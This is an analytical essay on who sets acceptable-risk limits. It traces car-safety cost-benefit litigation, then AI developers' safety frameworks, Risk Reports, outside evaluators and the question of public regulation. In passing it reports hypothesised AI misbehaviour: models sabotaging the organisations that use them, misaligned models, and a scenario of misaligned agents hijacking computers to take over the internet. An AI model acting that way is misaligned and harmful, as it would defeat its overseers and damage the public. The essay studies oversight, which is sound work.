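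Lawyers were still using Ivey's memo against GM a quarter of a century later. A speeding drunk driver had hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire severely burned her, her four children and a friend. The plaintiffs argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank farther from the bumper for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The trial judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

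Ivey's $2.20 is equivalent to 55 deaths a year, at $200,000 each, spread over five million new cars. Viscusi recalculated the benefit using the $7 million per death that economists used at the time of the trial, and got $77 a car, nine times the cost of moving the tank. Prices roughly quadrupled between 1973 and 2000, and adjusting for that brings the benefit down to about $20 a car, still more than twice the cost. So the jury had good reason to think GM had set too low a value on life, although Viscusi notes that the jurors reportedly based the $4.8 billion award on GM's advertising budget and profits rather than on any estimate of the lives at stake.

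### Experiments with mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors would be more lenient towards a company that had properly compared the costs and benefits of a safety improvement. The study gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of an invented case. In the case, a car maker decided against changing an electrical system, which would have cost $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and each respondent had to say whether the company should also pay punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi then tested two more versions on another 206 people.

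| What the company had done | Respondents favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that played no part in the decision (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

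The company that used NHTSA's value of $3 million per life had behaved much as the regulator would have, since saving each life would have cost $4 million. Respondents punished this company hardest. Viscusi thinks they treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt that a real penalty had to exceed it. In 2000 he wrote that doing an analysis also made punitive awards more frequent, but his 2015 article reports a change only in their size.

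He also blames hindsight. At trial, jurors compare a cheap part with somebody who has died, whereas the engineers were dealing with millions of cars and a small probability. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, wrote in a case about an escalator that the injured passenger comes to court as "a person, not a probability". The psychologist MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, doubts that hindsight explains the experiment. Hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an outcome was once you know it happened, but all of Viscusi's respondents knew about the same deaths. The experiment varied the company's reason for not spending the money. MacCoun suggests that ordinary ideas of blame may conflict with cost-benefit analysis, in which case the jurors aren't making a mistake. I find this explanation of the table more convincing.

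Philip Tetlock's research on "taboo trade-offs" is consistent with this. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues first asked 127 students from campus political groups to rate their outrage at buying and selling various things on a seven-point scale. Ordinary purchases such as food and housing averaged 2.68, while trade in things like votes, body parts and adoption rights averaged 4.48. Libertarians expressed little outrage at either.

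In the next experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. Outrage averaged 5.41 when the director spent the money on the hospital and 2.45 when he saved the boy. Even when he saved Johnny, outrage was higher if he had thought about it for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided at once (1.51). But when he had to choose which of two sick children would get a single liver, people thought better of him for taking a long time.

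### Objecting to the sum or to the company

People may react this way because they object to anyone weighing lives against money. Or they may accept that somebody has to do it, but object when a company does it in secret, for profit, with other people's lives. The difference matters for AI because a public limit would address the second objection but not the first.

People were angry at Tetlock's hospital director even though he would have spent the money on the hospital, which is evidence that profit isn't the whole problem. But Johnny was a named child in the hospital's care, while a car designer deals with strangers whom nobody can identify in advance. Emotion also seems to matter more than calculation here, since *What's bad is easy* reports experiments in which it was the main driver of responses to taboo trade-offs.

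People do not always object to weighing lives, however. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), they often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. Something similar may have happened in Viscusi's follow-up, where respondents were most lenient when they learned that the company had chosen other design changes that might save more lives for less money. The company was then weighing some lives against others, rather than against profit.

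Government agencies make these calculations openly. The Department of Transportation has used its value of a statistical life to decide on rules for tyre-pressure monitors, roof strength and truckers' working hours, without a scandal on the scale of the Pinto. That is weak evidence of public approval, since few people read regulatory analyses and no jury can award punitive damages against the department for one. Older people did protest when the US Environmental Protection Agency used a method that put a lower value on their lives, and the agency abandoned it in 2003. But they objected to the unequal values rather than to pricing lives at all.

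A regulator's judgment can at least help a company in court. In a Texas case over a seat-belt part, a jury awarded punitive damages against Ford after hearing about its cost-benefit analyses. An appeals court threw out the award because the part was consistent with ones NHTSA had found acceptable. The ruling is evidence of judges' views rather than the public's. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found state judges less inclined than jurors to demand zero risk.

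None of these experiments varied who did the calculation. A direct test would keep the deaths, the costs and the price of a life the same, but tell some people that a company had decided in private and others that an agency had decided after public hearings. Until someone runs that test, the most likely answer is that both objections are real. A public body that set a limit for AI would probably still face some anger, but less than a company would.

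### Learning not to write the number down

Car makers could see what happened to companies that wrote down their reasoning. Jurors in a Georgia case over GM's pickup trucks kept telling an interviewer that GM "knew", which a company can deny if it has never studied the danger.

GM's ignition-switch failure may be a result of this. The switch in several small models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. In 2005 a GM manager put the cost of a better switch at 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for machinery. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. GM did not begin the recall until 2014, although the law required it to report a safety defect within five days of identifying it. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had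 accepted 50 death claims. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed.

Viscusi found no sign that anyone at GM had compared the cost of a recall with the lives it might save. Valued at $9.1 million each, even 13 deaths come to $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. His calculation used deaths that GM could not have counted in 2007, but GM does not seem to have attempted its own forecast. GM told staff to keep terms such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "problem", "deathtrap" and "you're toast" out of their reports. GM officials classed the switch as a customer convenience issue.

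Viscusi's explanation is that decades of punitive verdicts had taught GM not to discuss danger frankly, though he admits that the link is unproven. An ordinary wish to avoid blame could have produced much the same culture, and GM's lawyers had reasons to worry about the word "defect" whether or not anyone did a cost-benefit analysis. Still, such verdicts do create a perverse incentive. A company that estimates the deaths, records its reasons and decides not to act gives a plaintiff's lawyer the best exhibit in the case, while a company that never makes the estimate leaves much less evidence. People face the same danger either way, but nobody can check the reasoning of a company that never made the estimate.

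Viscusi's remedy is a legal safe harbour. Plaintiffs could not use a company's cost-benefit analysis against it if the analysis followed federal methods, used the government's value of life, and found that a safety measure was not worth its cost. If the measure passed the test and the company still left it out, the company would lose this protection. The safe harbour would encourage better analysis, but the people at risk might never see it. Viscusi also suggests a stronger version, in which companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for review and approval. That would be a form of ratification, in which a public authority formally approves a risk tolerance that someone else proposed.

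AI developers have the same reason to avoid numbers. If a company wrote that it would accept a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe and one then occurred, plaintiffs would quote the sentence. A capability threshold is safer to publish because it doesn't include a number of deaths. This may be one reason developers prefer capability thresholds, although the difficulty of estimating the odds could explain the preference just as well.

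Viscusi's defence of corporate cost-benefit analysis is also weaker for AI than for cars. It works best when customers know the risk and can pay more for a safer product, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers. Viscusi says the market does not price every risk, and gives environmental hazards as an example that may need government regulation.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

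In February 2026 a shooter aged 18 killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including six at a secondary school. Months earlier she had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's systems flagged her account, and staff reviewed it and banned her, but the company did not tell the police. It says her activity did not meet the threshold it then used for referring users to them. According to *AI Governance* (2026), a CIVICUS Lens interview with the Harvard research fellow Caio Machado, plaintiffs allege that some employees wanted to alert the police and that company leaders overruled them.

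OpenAI's case resembles Ford's because the company itself chose how much danger to strangers would justify a call to the police. The people of Tumbler Ridge had no say in that choice and no way of knowing about it. There is no evidence, though, that OpenAI put a price on anyone's life.

Some threshold was unavoidable. Machado points out that a person who writes about violence may be working on a novel or describing a fear, and that a broad duty to report would push companies to send ambiguous cases to the police. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company flags 100,000 users a year and ten of them will go on to attack someone. A rule that caught nine of the ten but wrongly picked out 2% of the others would send the police the conversations of nine future attackers and about 2,000 harmless people. Choosing such a rule requires a value judgment about how many of these intrusions one prevented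 attack is worth.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The suit is one of 38 in a US federal court over the shooting. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the killings, as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Like the $11 part, the call seems a small step in hindsight. But a fair judgment has to count all the calls that a lower threshold would have required, and nobody can be sure what the police would have done with this one. Hindsight matters less to another complaint in the lawsuits, that OpenAI locked down its offices and called the San Francisco police over a threat to its own staff. The circumstances differed, but the contrast makes it easy to suspect that the company takes more care when its own people are in danger.

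Secrecy made the reaction worse. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the killer's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI says it gave the logs to the police in response to a legal request, but the province got them only by suing. Canada has no binding AI law, and Sharma also called for strong national safeguards (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

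OpenAI has since changed its criteria, under pressure from the Canadian government, and says it would now report the same activity. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Machado objects that outsiders can learn little from the number of referrals about how many real threats the company missed or how many users it wrongly reported. OpenAI also still sets the threshold itself and can change it again, and its pledge gives no independent body the power to review a decision or impose a penalty.

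## How AI developers decide what risk is acceptable

Frontier AI developers decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk to accept, much as OpenAI set its own threshold for calling the police, although they publish some of their reasoning. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's is the best one to follow closely because the company has rewritten it several times and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare what it promised the public in each.

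### "Below acceptable levels"

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which stayed in force until February 2026, repeated those words.

The promise relied on capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and add stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not add them immediately, it could use interim measures that gave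 the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable" risk. It wrote that the required safeguards should reduce risk to acceptable levels, so in practice a risk became acceptable once the safeguards Anthropic had chosen were in place. It said that commissioned and public research, experts, forecasters, other companies and internal discussion had shaped its choice of which dangers to prioritise. It did not list regulators or public consultation, although it described its policy as following the spirit of emerging government proposals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision about each model.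 They had to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

The promise also had an escape clause in a footnote. Under the first version, Anthropic might have loosened its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version was broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

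### Two lists in place of one promise

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

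Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers and its own commitments differ most on AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including thieves backed by the most capable states. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, thorough logs of its own AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. A company could keep these promises and still take a risk that its own recommendations would rule out.

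Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset about the loss of "hard commitments". He pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

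The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to be less than frank about whether a model had crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Car makers learned to avoid certain words for a similar reason.

Anthropic is right that one company's pause might achieve little. But its argument depends on predictions that are hard to test, mainly that rivals would not follow its example and that its own presence among the leaders makes the others safer. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to deal with the collective problem. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably think this of themselves.

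The argument is also a reason for someone other than a developer to set the limit, and Anthropic accepts this. It wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding who has to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic still sets its own limit, however, and Williams and Freund complained in March 2026 that it had lobbied less for stronger rules than its position implied. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since urged federal pauses in AI training.

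Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later accepted it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option, which is hard to dispute if Anthropic was never going to pause. But the old wording gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and breaking it would have been embarrassing. Publishing a report that admits to a high risk and then going ahead would probably provoke less of a reaction.

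To make up for the change, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself, the kind of arrangement Williams and Freund call a company "grading its own homework". Publishing the goals does at least let outsiders notice when the company misses one.

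### How the threshold for automated research moved

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research three times since February 2026.

| In force from | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| May 2025 (version 2.2) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic |
| February 2026 (3.0) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
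| April 2026 (3.1) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
| July 2026 (3.4) | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

The May 2025 row shows the lower of two thresholds that Anthropic then had for AI research. Two weeks before replacing this threshold, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company also wrote on its page of policy updates that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The new policy does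 not require that explanation, although Risk Reports may include some of the same information. Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the new definition. None of this proves that it changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and trouble measuring something is a good reason to redefine it.

To illustrate the July change with invented numbers, suppose AI capabilities rose by 10 points a year before AI tools helped with research. Other sources of progress have since slowed, so capabilities would now rise by 6 points a year without those tools, but they rise by 12 with them. That is enough under the April wording, because 12 is double the 6 points Anthropic would expect without AI's help. It is not enough under the July wording, because 12 is less than double the earlier 10. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company wants to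 catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress might well just continue. This position is sensible, but so is the opposite view, that AI contributing half of progress is reason enough for alarm.

A model that crosses this threshold also counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report on such a model omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. A definition that makes the threshold harder to cross therefore delays that duty.

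Other revisions gave outsiders slightly more power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) only required the company to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about which external reviewers to use. Since version 3.2, in late April, the company has needed the Trust's approval for its choice, and the Trust can request a review itself. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic redefined the danger from novel biological and chemical weapons. The earlier threshold covered models that could significantly help cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one is wider because it includes damage comparable to COVID-19, but narrower because it covers only models that can stand in for the world's few leading specialists. In July, Anthropic began to disclose each redaction as a matter of policy, but it stopped promising completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance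 and now promises them to at least 200 employees.

### How a Risk Report reaches its verdict

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses its models and explains whether their benefits to the world justify the risks. The first, from February 2026, is about 100 pages long and rates four dangers.

| Danger | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
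| AI rapidly automates research and development | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use AI to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced teams use AI to make novel ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic has described its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but the ratings in them are phrases such as "very low" rather than numbers. A reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, or whether two people at Anthropic would mean the same thing by it.

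Anthropic spends about four pages on the benefits. It argues that staying at the frontier lets it steer AI towards especially useful purposes, make safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and tell the world what AI can do. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, software connections that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, published safety research and support for a California AI law. In a two-sentence final judgment, Anthropic says it believes that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities". It adds the caveat that the effects of AI speeding up its own development are hard to analyse.

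This is a weak test. Anthropic puts no value on the benefits and does not estimate how many of them the world would get anyway from another developer. Others therefore cannot correct its judgment, as they could when Ford's analysts wrote down the price they put on a life. Still, if the risks are as low as the ratings suggest, the benefits need not be large to outweigh them. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have to rely more on the argument from benefits if risks rise.

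Anthropic's experts draft each risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, whereas version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required them to do so before moving forward.

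METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's treatment of automated research and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found significant problems with the rigour of the argument. According to METR, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's tests, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. This criticism is of the evidence and does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR did not publish the review until May, more than two months after Anthropic had reached its verdict.

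In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, its own AI. This review may well have caught errors, but it does not replace an independent one.

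METR reviewed the section on automated research again and published its findings in November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although the two groups had access to much of the same private evidence, they did not agree on whether the models had crossed the threshold, and only Anthropic's conclusion has consequences under the policy.

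The August report also revealed a failure that outsiders could hardly have found. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but it did not run the filters on contractors' conversations until April 2026. This left 133 million conversations unfiltered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report, written during that gap, listed the filters among Anthropic's main protections. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger may have been slight. Anthropic also disclosed the failure itself, which is a point in favour of Risk Reports. Still, for much of a year the people at risk were relying on an incomplete protection.

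### What happens when a rival moves first

Anthropic distinguishes two ways to measure a model's danger. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk is the risk one company's systems add to what other companies' systems already pose. A developer can justify releasing a much more dangerous model by pointing to marginal risk. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and a terrorist could use any of them. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would switch to another, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk. The total risk from all five could still be far more than the public would accept.

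If Anthropic believes that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it requires itself to say so, compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its rivals. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until it can contain the risk as well as they can. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in the situation it fears most, in which a careless competitor is level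 or ahead. Clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models must also be hard to get.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both make some of their safety commitments depend on what other developers do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to remain more protective than the other developer. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework present some measures as recommendations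 to the whole industry and make the company's own adoption of them depend partly on what others do.

| Company | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk is a major part of the case | No duty to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | May relax its requirements, under stated conditions |
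| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response to a dangerous capability | May not adopt some measures if others do not |

OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In all three cases, a careless company can indirectly lower the protection that the others give the public. Nuclear licensing avoided this weakness, since a British operator could not justify loosening its safety case by pointing to another operator's worse one.

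The frameworks do sometimes slow a company down. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI was delaying the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Without a threshold, that uncertainty might not have delayed the release.

### How much say outsiders have had

In May 2024, AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to involve governments in deciding what risk is acceptable. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They agreed to set these thresholds with "input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", and to explain how they had chosen them.

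The wording of the Seoul commitments gives companies a lot of discretion. Governments only advise, and each company decides when their advice is appropriate. The phrase "trusted actors" does not require companies to consult the public. Anthropic wrote that version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy helped it meet the commitments, but that version listed no government among its influences.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. One criterion is whether a developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators where it is available, when deciding how much risk to tolerate. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have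 scored only 52%. Hardly any of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance.

These scores need some caution because they measure what a company has written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. They also predate Anthropic's Risk Reports, which might have earned it some credit for openness. It is also debatable how far a developer should be marked down for lacking a number that nobody knows how to calculate. Marking a developer down for not consulting people is easier to justify, because no scientific obstacle prevents a company from asking them what they would accept.

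### Who can overrule the executives

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. A more unusual check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Its members have no financial stake in the company, so they can act against its commercial interests without losing money. But the board only has to consult them on changes to the policy and doesn't need their approval. Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that they also had the power to request an external review of the August Risk Report and had not used it. He would at least have requested one for the next report.

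Staff may be a better check than either body on whether Anthropic follows its own rules. Hundreds of them can read the unredacted reports. They can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm must also check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

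None of these people answers to the public. At Anthropic, the trustees probably come closest to representing the public, but the public has no part in choosing them and cannot remove them.

The money at stake has grown. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, a statement with over 1,000 signatories drew attention to the risks the company was taking. Anthropic had also just activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

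Eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's latest frontier model so that researchers could develop better protections, including against unauthorised hacking. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety could keep up with development. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

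The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some commercial cost for safety, but we can learn much less from it about their right to decide. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress. If it had decided to release the model in November, its policy would have given the public no way to object.

### Evaluators inside the companies

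The newest check is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

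This should fix part of the problem with Risk Reports. An evaluator who sees only a finished report must rely on the company to mention a gap like the one in the contractor filters, whereas someone working inside might find it. METR's November review, for which Anthropic gave it a lot of private data, shows that an evaluator with extensive access can still disagree in public. Anthropic had the right to redact the review, but METR was free to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

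Karpf, a critic of the arrangement, objects that bank supervision works because the law imposes it. A bank cannot choose its supervisor, narrow the inspection or end it when the findings become awkward, and the supervisor can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR works inside Anthropic by agreement, and its main power is to publish. Even an evaluator with complete integrity has to consider that a company could decline to renew its access.

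The companies can reply that waiting for a law would leave outsiders with less information in the meantime. Anthropic's policy already contains much of this reply. It describes external review as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. It proposes that independent bodies use voluntary arrangements until something stronger is in place, and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic and do not depend entirely on work from similar companies. A voluntary scheme could also train the people a future regulator would need to hire.

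That is a good reason to have embedded evaluators now, even for those who doubt that government is ready to take over. But it does not address Karpf's point about power. When METR found in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, the policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw a model, repeat the assessment or even respond.

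## Whether any US public body is ready to set the limit

An outside evaluator whom a company has invited in can publish a criticism but cannot order the company to stop. A public body could, if it had the power and knew enough to use it well. The developers' main defence of present practice is that no body in the United States yet meets that description. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

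- AI advances faster than legislators can write laws.
- Officials lack the expertise to judge the models, and enough access to them.
- No agency has a mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable.
- A limit in one country would not bind developers in another.
- So, for now, the developers have to decide.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its premises come mostly from two essays Dario Amodei published in 2026 and from OpenAI's policy papers. Its conclusion comes from the companies' practice of asking for rules and continuing to release models while they wait.

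Neither company defends this as a permanent arrangement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should determine the rules, and it opposes leaving the pace of AI to any one lab. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) asks for binding regulation, but he also worries that AI cannot safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies. The developers therefore take the fairly modest position that they should not be the ones to set the limit, but that nobody else can do it yet.

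### Whether Congress can keep up

Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a bill introduced today would probably become law too late.

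Anthropic's experience with its own policy is another reason to be careful with statutes. Amodei writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest dangers turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but Congress might leave a bad list in place for decades.

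That is a good argument against putting test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against putting a risk tolerance there, because a tolerance does not go out of date with each new model. The American nuclear safety goals date from 1986 and have outlasted several generations of reactor design. Congress could set the tolerance and leave an agency to revise the tests.

Governments have also moved faster than the argument implies. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents these laws as the start of a common national baseline. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, and by early August officials were reviewing a finished testing framework with four developers. But the state laws mostly require disclosure, and the federal framework is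 voluntary.

The developers also control part of the speed they complain about. In his September essay, Amodei calls on them to slow down, partly to give the public more time to deliberate. He would answer that no company can slow down much alone, and that some of the necessary coordination needs government support. That is fair, but it depends on the government acting in time, and the argument rests on the premise that it can't.

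### What officials don't know

Amodei, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. OpenAI thinks policymakers can see little of recursive self-improvement (AI's growing role in building its successors) and have no reliable way to measure it. The companies are not much better equipped to judge it, since Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research three times in a year.

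Officials know more than developers about some dangers. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate.

Access is a different problem from expertise, because the companies control it. Anthropic could offer officials the same access it has given METR. It might reasonably hesitate, since the information could leak, or an administration could use it against a company it disliked. But a company that withholds access cannot fairly cite officials' ignorance as a reason to keep the decision for itself.

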